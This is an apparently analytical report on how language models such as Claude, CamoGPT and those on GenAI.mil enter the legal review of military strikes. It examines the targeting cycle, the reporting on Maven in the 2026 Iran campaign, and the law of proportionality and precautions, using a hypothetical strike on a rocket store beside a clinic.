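# Language models in the legal review of military strikes and the judgment of proportionality

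## How a strike is legally reviewed, and what language models are known to do in the process

Before the armed forces of the United States or another NATO country carry out a planned strike, a military lawyer usually advises the commander on whether the law of armed conflict permits it. This lawyer is generally called a legal adviser, and in the United States is a judge advocate. Much of the advice concerns the proportionality rule, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The adviser works from a file prepared by others, and the commander decides whether to strike.

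Language models are AI systems trained on text that produce summaries, answers and drafts on request. Since 2024 the US military has run some of them on networks that carry secret information. Suppose a legal adviser opens the file on a proposed strike and finds a two-page summary and a draft legal opinion, both written by a model. The opinion concludes that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The adviser reads both documents, sees nothing wrong and signs the opinion. The commander reads the signed opinion and approves the strike. This raises the question of who judged whether the strike was proportionate.

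The scene is hypothetical. Two people with authority have signed the result, but it is possible that neither of them looked at the underlying intelligence or weighed the harm against the advantage. How much that matters depends partly on whether the model summarized the file, proposed a verdict or wrote the opinion. It also depends on at what stage the lawyer receives the file and how much time there is to read it.

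### The targeting cycle and the target file

US and NATO staffs run targeting as a cycle of six phases, which the American manual Joint Publication 3-60 and its NATO counterpart AJP-3.9 set out in nearly the same terms. Practice differs between headquarters, but the usual division of work is this:

| Phase | What the commander and staff do | What the legal adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The commander sets what the attacks should achieve, which targets need higher approval and which places are off limits | Advises on the rules of engagement and the no-strike list |
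| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts research possible targets and nominate some for attack | Advises whether each nominee is a lawful military target |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Checks the estimate and asks about weapons or timings that would harm fewer civilians |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves a ranked list and the staff assign units to it | Gives an opinion on the proposed strikes, including their proportionality |
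| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan the mission, confirm that the target is still valid and attack | Advises when the facts change, including on whether to cancel |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the damage and recommend whether to strike again | Reviews any new attack and assists inquiries into civilian harm |

The second phase contains two checks. In vetting, intelligence analysts assess whether the information about the target is accurate. In validation, the staff confirm that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. A legal adviser normally takes part in validation and relies on the results of vetting, so the adviser may mistake an error that vetting missed for an established fact.

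Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, by the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi, describes the American process more plainly, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of sites, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist called a weaponeer pairs targets with munitions, and a lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of the potential strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff break down into air tasking orders, the daily instructions to aircrews, for up to two days ahead. The lawyer therefore advises after the weaponeer has chosen the munitions and before planners write the war plan, when many other people have already worked on the target.

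The lawyer reviews a proposed strike's target file, which US staffs keep as an electronic folder. The file identifies and locates the target, describes what it does for the enemy and why losing it would hurt them, and includes the supporting images and intelligence reports. It also lists what stands nearby, such as homes, clinics or a water plant. Later in the targeting cycle, the staff add the proposed weapon, the direction and time of attack, and the collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the civilian harm that weapon would cause at that place and time. US staffs work through up to five levels of this estimate and stop at the level where the risk to civilians is low enough. Only the fifth level produces an expected number of casualties, so the file on a strike that passed at a lower level may contain no casualty figure.

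The entries in a file also differ in age and reliability. The description of a building may be years older than last night's image of it. Old data of this kind appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A lawyer who opens the file can see dates and sources, but a lawyer who reads a summary can see them only if the summary includes them.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which the staff know the target in advance and build the file over days or longer. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of Georgetown University, puts the lead time for planned air missions at 72 hours. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that cycle, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter. Staffs handle these during the fifth phase, in a quick sequence that American officers call find,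 fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal adviser then typically sits in the operations centre and gives advice by voice or chat, sometimes within minutes, based on a few images, a location and a hurried harm estimate. The same proportionality rule applies, but the adviser has less information and less time to ask for more.

Staffs have reason to want a language model's help with the long file that a planned strike produces, and with answering quickly when a target is fleeting. The difference between the two kinds of strike may also shrink. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI tools give the Pentagon a chance to revisit the 72-hour timeline, which has stood for decades, though they say the software they propose for this does not yet exist.

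### What a language model does with a file

A language model works by predicting text. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of documents. Further training on examples and ratings steers it towards useful answers. When a user supplies a target file and asks for a summary, the model processes the file and the request as one long text, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats until the summary is complete. It drafts a legal opinion in the same way, but also draws on the pattern of legal opinions in its training or on a template supplied by the user. Many systems first retrieve relevant documents, and recent models produce pages of intermediate working before the answer. None of this guarantees that the file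 supports every sentence of the result, or that the result mentions everything in the file that matters.

Staffs try to manage this with written instructions. *Designing AI Integration* (2026), an article in the Army's field artillery bulletin, reproduces instructions for a model to stay within the sources provided, cite them explicitly, and stop and ask if information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The model's task was to work out the enemy's most likely course of action, but the same rules would suit a legal summary quite well. They make the desired behaviour more likely but do not confirm that it happened.

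Most of the AI in military targeting is of an older type than language models. Computer-vision software labels objects in images, and an analyst can look at the image to check whether an object labelled as a truck is one. An analyst can't check what a language model writes about a whole file as quickly. James O'Donnell drew the same contrast in a March 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review*, which survives as a repost in Infotechzy, *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026). He wrote that the output of generative models is easier to access than the older map display but harder to verify.

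### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The best-known use of language models in connection with real strikes was inside Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or advises a human decision but does not itself release a weapon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Maven to a 2017 project to apply AI to military work and describes a single map-based screen that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike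 from the same screen.

Language models were added to this system late. According to CSIS, Maven's users access them through a layer of Palantir software, which has one tool for analysing uploaded documents, another for interactive assistants and a third for building functions without writing code. Anthropic's model Claude powered that layer, because Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks. Part of this account rests on unpublished Palantir documents, which are good evidence of the features the company supplies but much weaker evidence of how soldiers use them. CSIS relies on a 2023 demonstration and a company blog post to suggest how the tools might be used.

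The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit roughly a thousand targets in the first day. Statements by named officials, newspaper reports based on unnamed people, and inferences by outside analysts provide the public's information about AI in that campaign, with differing reliability.

Named officials have broadly confirmed this account. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven combined information on enemy positions into a common picture. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that he also said Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote on 11 March that advanced AI tools reduce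 processes that took hours or days to seconds, while "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In these remarks, neither man attributed a particular function to Claude or mentioned legal review.

Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites *Washington Post* reporting that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. "The system" could mean Claude or Maven, which has many older components, and a language model would be the source of the targets only if it means Claude.

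Forecast International thinks the second reading is more likely. Carchidi calls the belief that Claude was the main driver of American target selection apparently mistaken, "though not without some basis in reality", for two reasons. First, Joshi describes Claude as coordinating other modules in some unspecified way, so Maven could work without it, though with more manual steps. Second, the historian Kevin Baker has shown that the software for fusing data and assessing damage is older than language models, which means Claude was added to a system that already worked. Carchidi also says that Claude did not directly recommend targets and that people selected all of them.

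His argument is sensible, but he concedes that his picture of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative, and much of it comes from a single journalist. There is also some evidence against it. CSIS reports the view of Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Maven programme, that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. A model that does this influences what people look at, even if it never names a target. Days into the war, the Soufan Center wrote in *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) that Central Command had "likely" reached Claude through Palantir's platforms. That was an inference at the time, and CSIS's later account is consistent with it. The safest conclusion is that Claude was part of Maven during the campaign and helped people query and organise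 intelligence. Its role in choosing any particular target is unknown.

### The report of "automated reasoning" about law

In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported, in coverage of the Iran war, that Palantir's system recommends weapons based partly on stockpiles and past performance against similar targets. In The Decoder's paraphrase of the report, the system also "uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike". If a language model literally did this, it would be recommending whether to judge a strike lawful during a war.

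The Decoder relays the claim in one clause, without naming an official, citing a document or giving an example. That leaves unclear which component does the evaluating, which legal rule it applies, what appears on the screen and whether a lawyer ever sees it.

A journalist working from a short briefing could use the term "automated reasoning" for very different tools. In computer science, it usually means deriving conclusions from formally stated rules, which does not require a language model. Software that compares a target's coordinates with the no-strike list would qualify, as would a routine that blocks a file from being forwarded until somebody has entered an approved harm estimate. These tools enforce conditions that people have already set, and lawyers have little reason to object to them. It would be a much larger step for a model to process the whole file and answer whether the expected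 deaths are excessive.

CSIS lists six basic capabilities of Maven from Palantir's documents, including target management, AI-enabled planning and generative AI. None of the six is a legal assessment of strikes, though CSIS does not present the list as complete. The closest entry concerns foreign disclosure, the decision whether to share an intelligence product with an ally. Maven offers a "policy library" that runs on a language model, where staff can look up the rules on disclosure. This is a documented use of a language model in law-related military work, and it shows that Palantir has built such a tool for one body of rules. It does not show that anyone has built one for the law of targeting, and the *Guardian*'s clause remains an unconfirmed report.

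### Plans, rankings and orders

Evidence from outside the Iran war is easier to assess because soldiers have described some trials under their own names. The fullest account is *AI in Corps Targeting*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, officers connected with the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, which Maxwell commands. In May 2025 the brigade tested CamoGPT, the Army's own language model chatbot, during an exercise in Europe. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, CamoGPT was first deployed in spring 2024 and has 75,000 users. It can process both secret and unclassified data.

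The pilot ran over a five-day training cycle timed to follow the air tasking process. Using plain-text prompts and structured documents, planners gave CamoGPT the information a targeting staff would have: the expected layout of enemy forces, a list of the most valuable targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the plan of manoeuvre. The model returned several courses of action, each with ranked targets, an order of attack, the surveillance it required and a resupply forecast. The brigade compared these with courses of action that human planners had developed for the same problem. The comparison covered only lethal ground-launched fire.

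CamoGPT was much faster than the human planners, producing workable plans in under five minutes. It also identified gaps in surveillance coverage, faults in the sequence of fires and supply limits that a tired staff might have missed. The human plans were better at coordinating fire with movement, at deception and at context. Maxwell and colleagues add that CamoGPT could not analyse terrain, struggled with badly structured inputs and lacked the judgment to interpret the commander's intent. They do not say how many plans they compared or who graded them. As officers writing about their own brigade's project, they have some interest in its success, so the weaknesses they admit are more persuasive than the strengths they report.

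The list of inputs includes no information about civilians, no no-strike list and no collateral damage estimate, and the article does not mention a lawyer. The resulting ranking of targets was based on military value alone. This is not a fault in a narrow experiment, but it limits what anyone can infer from it about proportionality. The officers planned to make CamoGPT compatible with the joint prioritised target list, which a commander approves in the fourth phase of the cycle. If that went ahead, the model's output would be one step away from the legal adviser's review.

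Other units have had mixed results with the same task. According to Breaking Defense (2026), an Army brigade that went through a realistic battle simulation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April found AI no good for developing courses of action but useful for testing them and for getting orders to lower units faster. A general told reporters that AI in an Air Force experiment produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans were not viable (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That report refers to AI algorithms in general, so the result may not concern language models.

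The only source on language models ranking targets in a real campaign is an unnamed defence official, interviewed by *MIT Technology Review* in an article reposted by Infotechzy. The official described how staff might load a list of possible targets into a generative AI system on a classified network, then ask it to analyse the information and prioritise the targets, considering factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check the result. The official gave this as an example of how things might work and would neither confirm nor deny that it happens now. The official also said that generative AI was already shortening the targeting process, but did not answer when the interviewer, O'Donnell, asked how much time is saved once people double-check the output. The interview is weak evidence that the military ranks targets this way, but fairly strong evidence that people inside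 the Pentagon consider target ranking a natural job for a chatbot.

The use of language models for drafting is better documented, though for operations orders rather than legal reviews. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published a staff's account of a planning session in which officers talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, they had a first draft of a brigade operations order in the correct format, written by a language model from the transcript. The officers had done their thinking before the model wrote the draft, whereas the lawyer in the opening example receives the draft first and has to do any thinking afterwards.

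### GenAI.mil and the models in use now

The tool that most military lawyers can use at their desks is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial language models. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Researchers at Fudan University quote a Pentagon statement that over 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months.

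GenAI.mil is cleared only for data up to the sensitive unclassified level. Target files are normally classified, so a legal adviser would not be allowed to load one into it. The adviser could still use it to look up a treaty article, tidy a template or draft training material, and habits formed on that work may carry over to classified systems with similar tools. At least some managers encourage AI use. One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not let staff bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once. A second official complained that work that takes twenty minutes with a commercial model at home takes four hours on government systems. Both spoke anonymously, and neither was describing legal work.

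The models available for classified work have changed since the Iran war began. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge found the designation illegal in August, but Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September in a parallel case under a different law.

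The software migration went ahead in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Maven's users now had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. According to Michael, they found Grok faster and liked ChatGPT better than Claude. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story that Prensa Libre carried in Spanish, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the same story, adds that the department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems.

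The March 2026 accounts of Claude in Maven describe a combination that no longer exists. In his remarks, Michael compared the replacements by popularity and speed but did not say how often each model omits or misstates facts in a summary, which a legal adviser would need to know. A result for one model would not automatically hold for the next.

It has also become harder to find out who is responsible. In November the office that runs Maven, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, removed all but its top two officials from its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme.

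### Strike opinions

No public document shows a language model writing the legal opinion on a real strike, or recommending a verdict on proportionality that a lawyer or commander then adopted. The *Guardian*'s clause about automated reasoning comes closest to reporting such a recommendation, but it gives too little detail to establish that one was made and adopted. The experts who voiced alarm in the first days of the Iran war were not describing either use. Craig Jones, whose book *The War Lawyers* is about military legal advisers, warned that the machine was recommending what to target faster, in some ways, than the speed of thought, in remarks repeated by Fortune (2026). His warning was about the selection of targets, which affects the lawyers only indirectly.

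This silence is poor evidence either way. Strike opinions are normally classified along with the files they concern, and governments treat legal advice as confidential in any case, so legal advisers could commonly use language models to draft opinions without leaving a public trace. They do appear to have the opportunity. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that every American combatant command held licences for Maven by early 2026. Maven includes a tool that lets users give their own documents to a language model, and it runs on the classified networks where target files are kept. A legal adviser with an account could ask the model to summarise a file, give a view on it or draft an opinion, but it is not publicly known whether legal advisers do so.

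## What a proportionality judgment consists of

The people who approve a strike have to answer the same legal question whether or not their legal adviser uses a language model. In an invented example, an enemy force has stored forty rockets in a shed beside a working clinic. It is now 13:00. Military planners expect a strike at 14:00, when the clinic is busy, to kill six civilians, and a strike at 03:00, when it is nearly empty, to kill one. Intelligence reports indicate that the enemy will move the rockets within twelve hours, so the shed will probably be empty by 03:00.

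### The wording of the rule

The written rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits, as indiscriminate, any attack that "may be expected" to incidentally kill or injure civilians or damage civilian property, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching one that would fail this test, and an attack already under way must be stopped if it becomes apparent that it would fail.

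The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American commanders. The rule binds them as customary international law, which arises from practices that states generally follow and regard as obligatory. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the Red Cross study of customary law, concludes that state practice has established the rule both for wars between states and for conflicts that involve armed groups. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains the rule in very similar words.

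"Expected" harm is harm that people could foresee before the attack. Gillard (2018), writing for the think tank Chatham House, asks whether the attack would cause the harm and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Gillard counts disease as injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is currently hard to identify and measure. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, take a narrower view, excluding stress, fear and inconvenience and counting later effects only if they are an expected consequence of the attack and more than a mere possibility. On either view, the clinic estimate should include a patient who dies a week later because the strike cut the power to a ventilator, provided the planners could foresee the death. The two views might differ over lasting psychological injury to the survivors.

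The enemy probably broke the law by storing rockets next to a clinic, since each side must, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from civilians. But the attacker must still count the patients when judging proportionality. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo for almost two years. In that case, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), it ruled that an attacker must respect proportionality even when the defender has failed in this duty.

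The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct". *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), a post on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, takes this to exclude hypothetical or speculative gains. It quotes the Pentagon's manual, which requires a good-faith expectation that the attack will make a relevant contribution to the goal of the operation. But the manual does not limit the advantage to immediate or tactical gains. A commander may assess it in the context of the whole war strategy and count the combined effect of several strikes.

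This gives the commander at the clinic a fair amount of discretion. Destroying forty rockets is clearly a concrete advantage, and "weakening the enemy's will" is too vague to be one. A harder case is the claim that this strike, together with strikes on nine other stores, would end the rocket threat to a harbour. American doctrine allows the commander to count that advantage, but it is worth counting only if the other nine strikes are going to happen.

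No treaty defines "excessive". *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by JINSA, a Washington institute that works on US and Israeli security, argues that the harm must exceed the advantage by much more than a slight margin. Articles of War also rejects the image of a balanced scale. The wording supports this reading, since the drafters could have written "greater than". The reading favours the attacker in close cases and leaves open how large the imbalance must be. Wright, who had served as a legal adviser to a commanding general in Iraq, tried to clarify the word for judge advocates in *'Excessive' ambiguity* and concluded that there is no bright line.

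### Why precautions come first

Article 57 sets out other duties before it reaches this comparison. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must then take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Finally, they must refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. In the Galić case, the ICTY judges likewise described commanders verifying the target before considering proportionality. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the duty to take precautions under customary law.

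The order matters in practice because the expected death toll of the strike on the shed depends on the weapon and the time chosen. A staff that weighs six deaths against the value of the rockets before considering other times may be using the wrong number. Proportionality applies to the harm that remains after the staff has taken all feasible steps to reduce it.

A strike can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. If the rockets were going to stay in the shed for a week, a strike at 14:00 would breach the duty to minimise harm, however valuable the rockets were, because a strike that night would destroy the same rockets and probably kill one person instead of six.

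All of this depends on what is "feasible", a limit that Queguiner also places on the list of precautions in an article for the Red Cross's journal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its online casebook that the word's meaning is often controversial in practice, and that the importance and urgency of destroying the target may influence it. In the decision about the clinic, urgency may therefore make waiting until 03:00 unfeasible, and it may also increase the military advantage of striking at 14:00.

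The report that the rockets will move therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the death estimate. If it comes from one doubtful source, waiting may be feasible. The staff should also ask whether a smaller warhead would destroy the shed, and whether a drone could follow the trucks so that an aircraft could attack them on an empty road. Article 57 requires an effective warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit one. Here a warning would also reach the people guarding the rockets, who could move them early.

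*Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*, an article in a Vanderbilt law journal, cites an argument by Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former Army lawyer, that precautions often fit "instinctive military logic" better than "the more amorphous proportionality rule". This seems right, because officers choose weapons and times for every attack anyway and can check most of the facts on which the choice depends. After choosing the best option available, they still have to decide whether the civilian deaths they expect are acceptable under the law, a question they can't settle by gathering more facts.

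The duties also continue after approval. If a school bus stops outside the clinic at 13:50, the estimate of six deaths is out of date, and somebody has to notice the bus and have the power to stop the strike.

### The reasonable commander

People weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently, so lawyers needed a standard. The best-known one comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY and reported in 2000. The committee wrote that the main problem with proportionality was what the principle meant and how to apply it, rather than whether it existed. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, and that commanders with different training and national histories would also disagree in close cases. It suggested relying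 on the judgment of the "reasonable military commander", and expected that there would be many cases in which such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

This was advice to a prosecutor, not a court ruling. It also isn't neutral, because the committee said that a lawyer and a commander would probably weigh the same facts differently, and then chose the commander's judgment as the standard.

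Three years later, the judges in the ICTY's Galić case used a slightly different test. They asked whether someone reasonably well informed, who was in the attacker's position and made reasonable use of the available information, could have foreseen that the attack would cause excessive civilian casualties. This test protects commanders from hindsight, because the imagined person has only the information that was available at the time, but it doesn't excuse a commander who ignored some of that information. If the clinic's opening hours were in an annex that nobody read, they were still available, and a reasonable person would have used them.

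Henderson and Reece point out that the phrase "reasonable military commander" does not appear in Article 57. The duty belongs to those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack, whatever their rank. The reasonable commander is only the standard for judging what they did. Henderson and Reece call this standard "objective but qualified". It is objective because a hypothetical reasonable commander must have been able to reach the same conclusion, however sincere the real commander was. It is qualified because this hypothetical commander has a commander's training and experience, and works with the same information and under the same pressure as the real one.

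Two commanders could therefore disagree about the clinic and both stay within the law. The standard rules out conclusions that no reasonable commander could reach, but someone still has to choose among those that remain.

### Two sides without a common unit

Part of the difficulty is that expected harm and military advantage have different units. Harm is counted in deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, and advantage in rockets destroyed, soldiers protected or days gained. A formula that compared them would need an exchange rate, such as the number of civilian deaths that destroying ten rockets can justify, and neither the treaty nor customary law supplies one. Better data would not solve this, because a staff could know exactly how many people would die at the clinic and still not know whether that was too many.

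The committee that reported to the prosecutor of the ICTY described weighing military advantage against civilian harm as a comparison between "unlike quantities and values". It left four questions unresolved: what relative values the attacker should assign to the two, what belongs in each total, over what time and area to measure them, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians. The committee thought that people might have to answer these questions case by case.

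Even the civilian harm side of the comparison is hard to reduce to a count of deaths. Provost and Wijenayake (2024) argue in *Collateral kids* that attackers must give harm to a child a higher value than harm to an adult. If they are right, six expected deaths in a children's clinic would weigh more than six in a clinic for adults.

Military advantage and civilian harm can still be compared. The same committee gave two easy examples. Bombing a refugee camp is prohibited if the camp's only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers, while an air strike on an ammunition dump should not be prohibited just because one farmer is ploughing nearby. People can agree on such cases without a rule for how much military advantage justifies a given amount of civilian harm, but agreement becomes harder as the two sides come closer to balancing.

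Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because anyone with a working speedometer can tell whether a driver has broken it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because applying it means judging the weather, the traffic and the road. Proportionality works like a standard, although lawyers commonly call it a rule. Experts disagree about whether a language model could apply such a standard, and the discussion of machine recommendations covers that dispute.

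Courts have given little guidance. In the Prlić case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the destruction of the Old Bridge at Mostar by Bosnian Croat forces. They found that the bridge was essential to the opposing army and that its loss cut off almost all possibility of resupply, but held by a majority that the effect on the town's Muslim civilians was disproportionate. Henderson and Reece think this was wrong, partly because the judges counted psychological effects and partly because they did not really weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage. The appeal judges, also by a majority, held that the bridge's destruction could not in itself count as wanton because the bridge was a military target, and they did not address the arguments about proportionality.

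### Damage estimates and cut-off values

To apply a standard of this kind, military staffs quantify what they can, mainly through the collateral damage estimate. A simplified estimate of deaths multiplies the area the weapon would endanger by the population density at that time of day and by the share of people in that area whom the weapon would kill. Suppose the weapon endangers 300 square metres of the clinic. At 14:00, with eight people per hundred square metres, 24 people would be in that area, and if a quarter of them would die, the estimate is six deaths. At 03:00, only four people would be there, so the estimate is one.

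American planners have used tables of population density and software for this work, including a program nicknamed "Bugsplat". The resulting estimates are useful, particularly for comparing weapons and times of attack, but they often leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects. These omissions matter a great deal when the target is a shed full of rockets next to a clinic. An adviser should ask whether the figure of six allows for the rockets exploding. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the harm, not the military advantage.

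A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the highest expected number of civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike without asking a higher authority. If the value were three, the local commander could approve the strike at 03:00 but would have to refer the one at 14:00 to a higher authority. The United States sometimes set the value at zero, and it was reportedly thirty in the Iraq war that began in 2003. According to Defense Daily, numerical cut-offs came into wider use during the campaign in Iraq and Syria under the Obama administration, when the process was supposed to take account of urban density, the value of the target and the surrounding buildings. The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018, and the change attracted little attention.

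A cut-off value for expected civilian deaths determines who decides on a strike, but a strike can be unlawful below it or lawful above it. One expected death would be excessive if the target were a camp where people knit socks. Six might not be excessive if the strike would stop rockets that were about to hit a crowded barracks.

American forces relied on numerical measures long before these tools existed. During the Vietnam War, officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages for enemy presence and government control, but subjective entries and manipulated data undermined the scores. Critics later coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the mistake of disregarding whatever is hard to measure. Early damage estimates dealt mainly with infrastructure, and planners later extended them to civilian deaths. After 2001 the United States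 combined drones with software that analysed patterns of behaviour, and added the cut-off values. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) regards AI decision-support systems as the next step in this history and warns that they may reduce proportionality to numerical computation.

More specifically, Dorsey objects that cut-off values anchor the legal judgment, meaning that people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. A commander who has worked for months with a cut-off of ten may begin to regard nine deaths as normal, and may look less hard for a weapon or a strike time that would reduce nine to two. The number was only supposed to determine which office makes the decision, but it becomes a measure of acceptable harm.

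One reply comes from Corn, who explains that these values were procedural triggers that made commanders pause and send the more harmful strikes to someone senior. They never defined how much harm the law allows, so on this view removing the number would remove a safeguard without changing the legal test.

Corn describes the purpose of the values and Dorsey their possible effect on the people who use them, so both could be right. Psychologists have found anchoring in many kinds of numerical judgment, which makes Dorsey's concern plausible. Showing anchoring in targeting would require strike records, which are normally classified and might still be ambiguous. A cluster of approved strikes just below the cut-off could mean that commanders relaxed once they were under the limit, or that staffs chose smaller weapons to get under it, which would have saved lives. Dorsey's argument applies to any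 number or verdict that a commander sees before thinking about the case, whether or not it comes from AI.

### Six deaths and four different answers

The clinic case shows that the death estimate alone does little to determine whether a strike is proportionate. In each row of the table below, the staff expect a strike at 14:00 to kill six civilians, but the other facts differ.

| What the staff know at 13:00 | Expected deaths at 14:00 | Likely legal result |
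|---|---|---|
| The enemy will take the rockets away this evening and fire them tonight at a barracks housing 400 soldiers | 6 | Probably lawful, if no less harmful way of stopping them is feasible |
| The rockets will leave this evening, but they are obsolete and the enemy has no launcher that fits them | 6 | Probably unlawful, because the harm is excessive |
| The rockets are dangerous but will stay in the shed for a week | 6 | Unlawful, because a strike at 03:00 would gain the same advantage with less harm |
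| The rockets will leave this evening for a reserve depot, and the enemy may use them in some weeks' time | 6 | Reasonable commanders could disagree |

In the first two rows, the advantage changes the answer, and in the third, the timing does. Armed forces most need a judgment for the last row, and making the estimate more precise would not help them reach it.

The strike with the lower death estimate may even be the worse one. If the enemy empties the shed at midnight, as the intelligence suggests, an attack at 03:00 would be expected to kill one person and gain nothing. A commander who compared only the two death estimates would choose to attack at 03:00.

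Articles of War gives a similar example from ground combat. An enemy tank stands near civilian homes, and destroying it would probably kill people inside them. If the tank is on a hilltop and is holding up the advance of a battalion of about a thousand soldiers, destroying it offers a high military advantage and the attack may be proportionate. If the battalion is instead dispersed around a town it is defending, and the tank is approaching slowly, a commander may give its destruction less weight, and the attack may be disproportionate even though the expected harm is the same. The description of the tank and the casualty estimate could be identical in both files, so a reviewer would also need to know what the battalion was trying to do.

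Commanders sometimes have to make the comparison again within seconds. In another of the article's examples, a special operations commander has approved a drone strike on a senior enemy leader who is driving alone through the countryside. Just before the attack, the leader picks up a hitchhiker. The commander must now weigh the strategic value of killing the leader against the expected death or injury of a civilian whom the staff's estimate did not include.

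### Four conditions of genuine judgment

In the rest of this report, "genuine judgment" means that a person with authority knows the material facts, weighs them, reaches a conclusion, is free to refuse, and can give their own reasons. No treaty contains this list. The law supports some parts more strongly than others, and the last part goes beyond the law.

Knowledge has the firmest support. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the Galić test assumes reasonable use of the available information. A commander must know the material facts, meaning those that could change the answer, but can't be required to review every image and report, since armed forces could not function that way. At the clinic, the material facts include how many people are expected to die, what the rockets could do, when the rockets will move and how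 reliable the source for that timing is. Someone who knew about the six deaths but not about the twelve hours could not make the judgment, however carefully they thought.

The words "excessive in relation to" require weighing, because nobody can find harm excessive in relation to an advantage without comparing the two. Article 57 places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s were presumably thinking of people. This strongly suggests that a person must make the comparison, but the text does not expressly say so, and some experts disagree.

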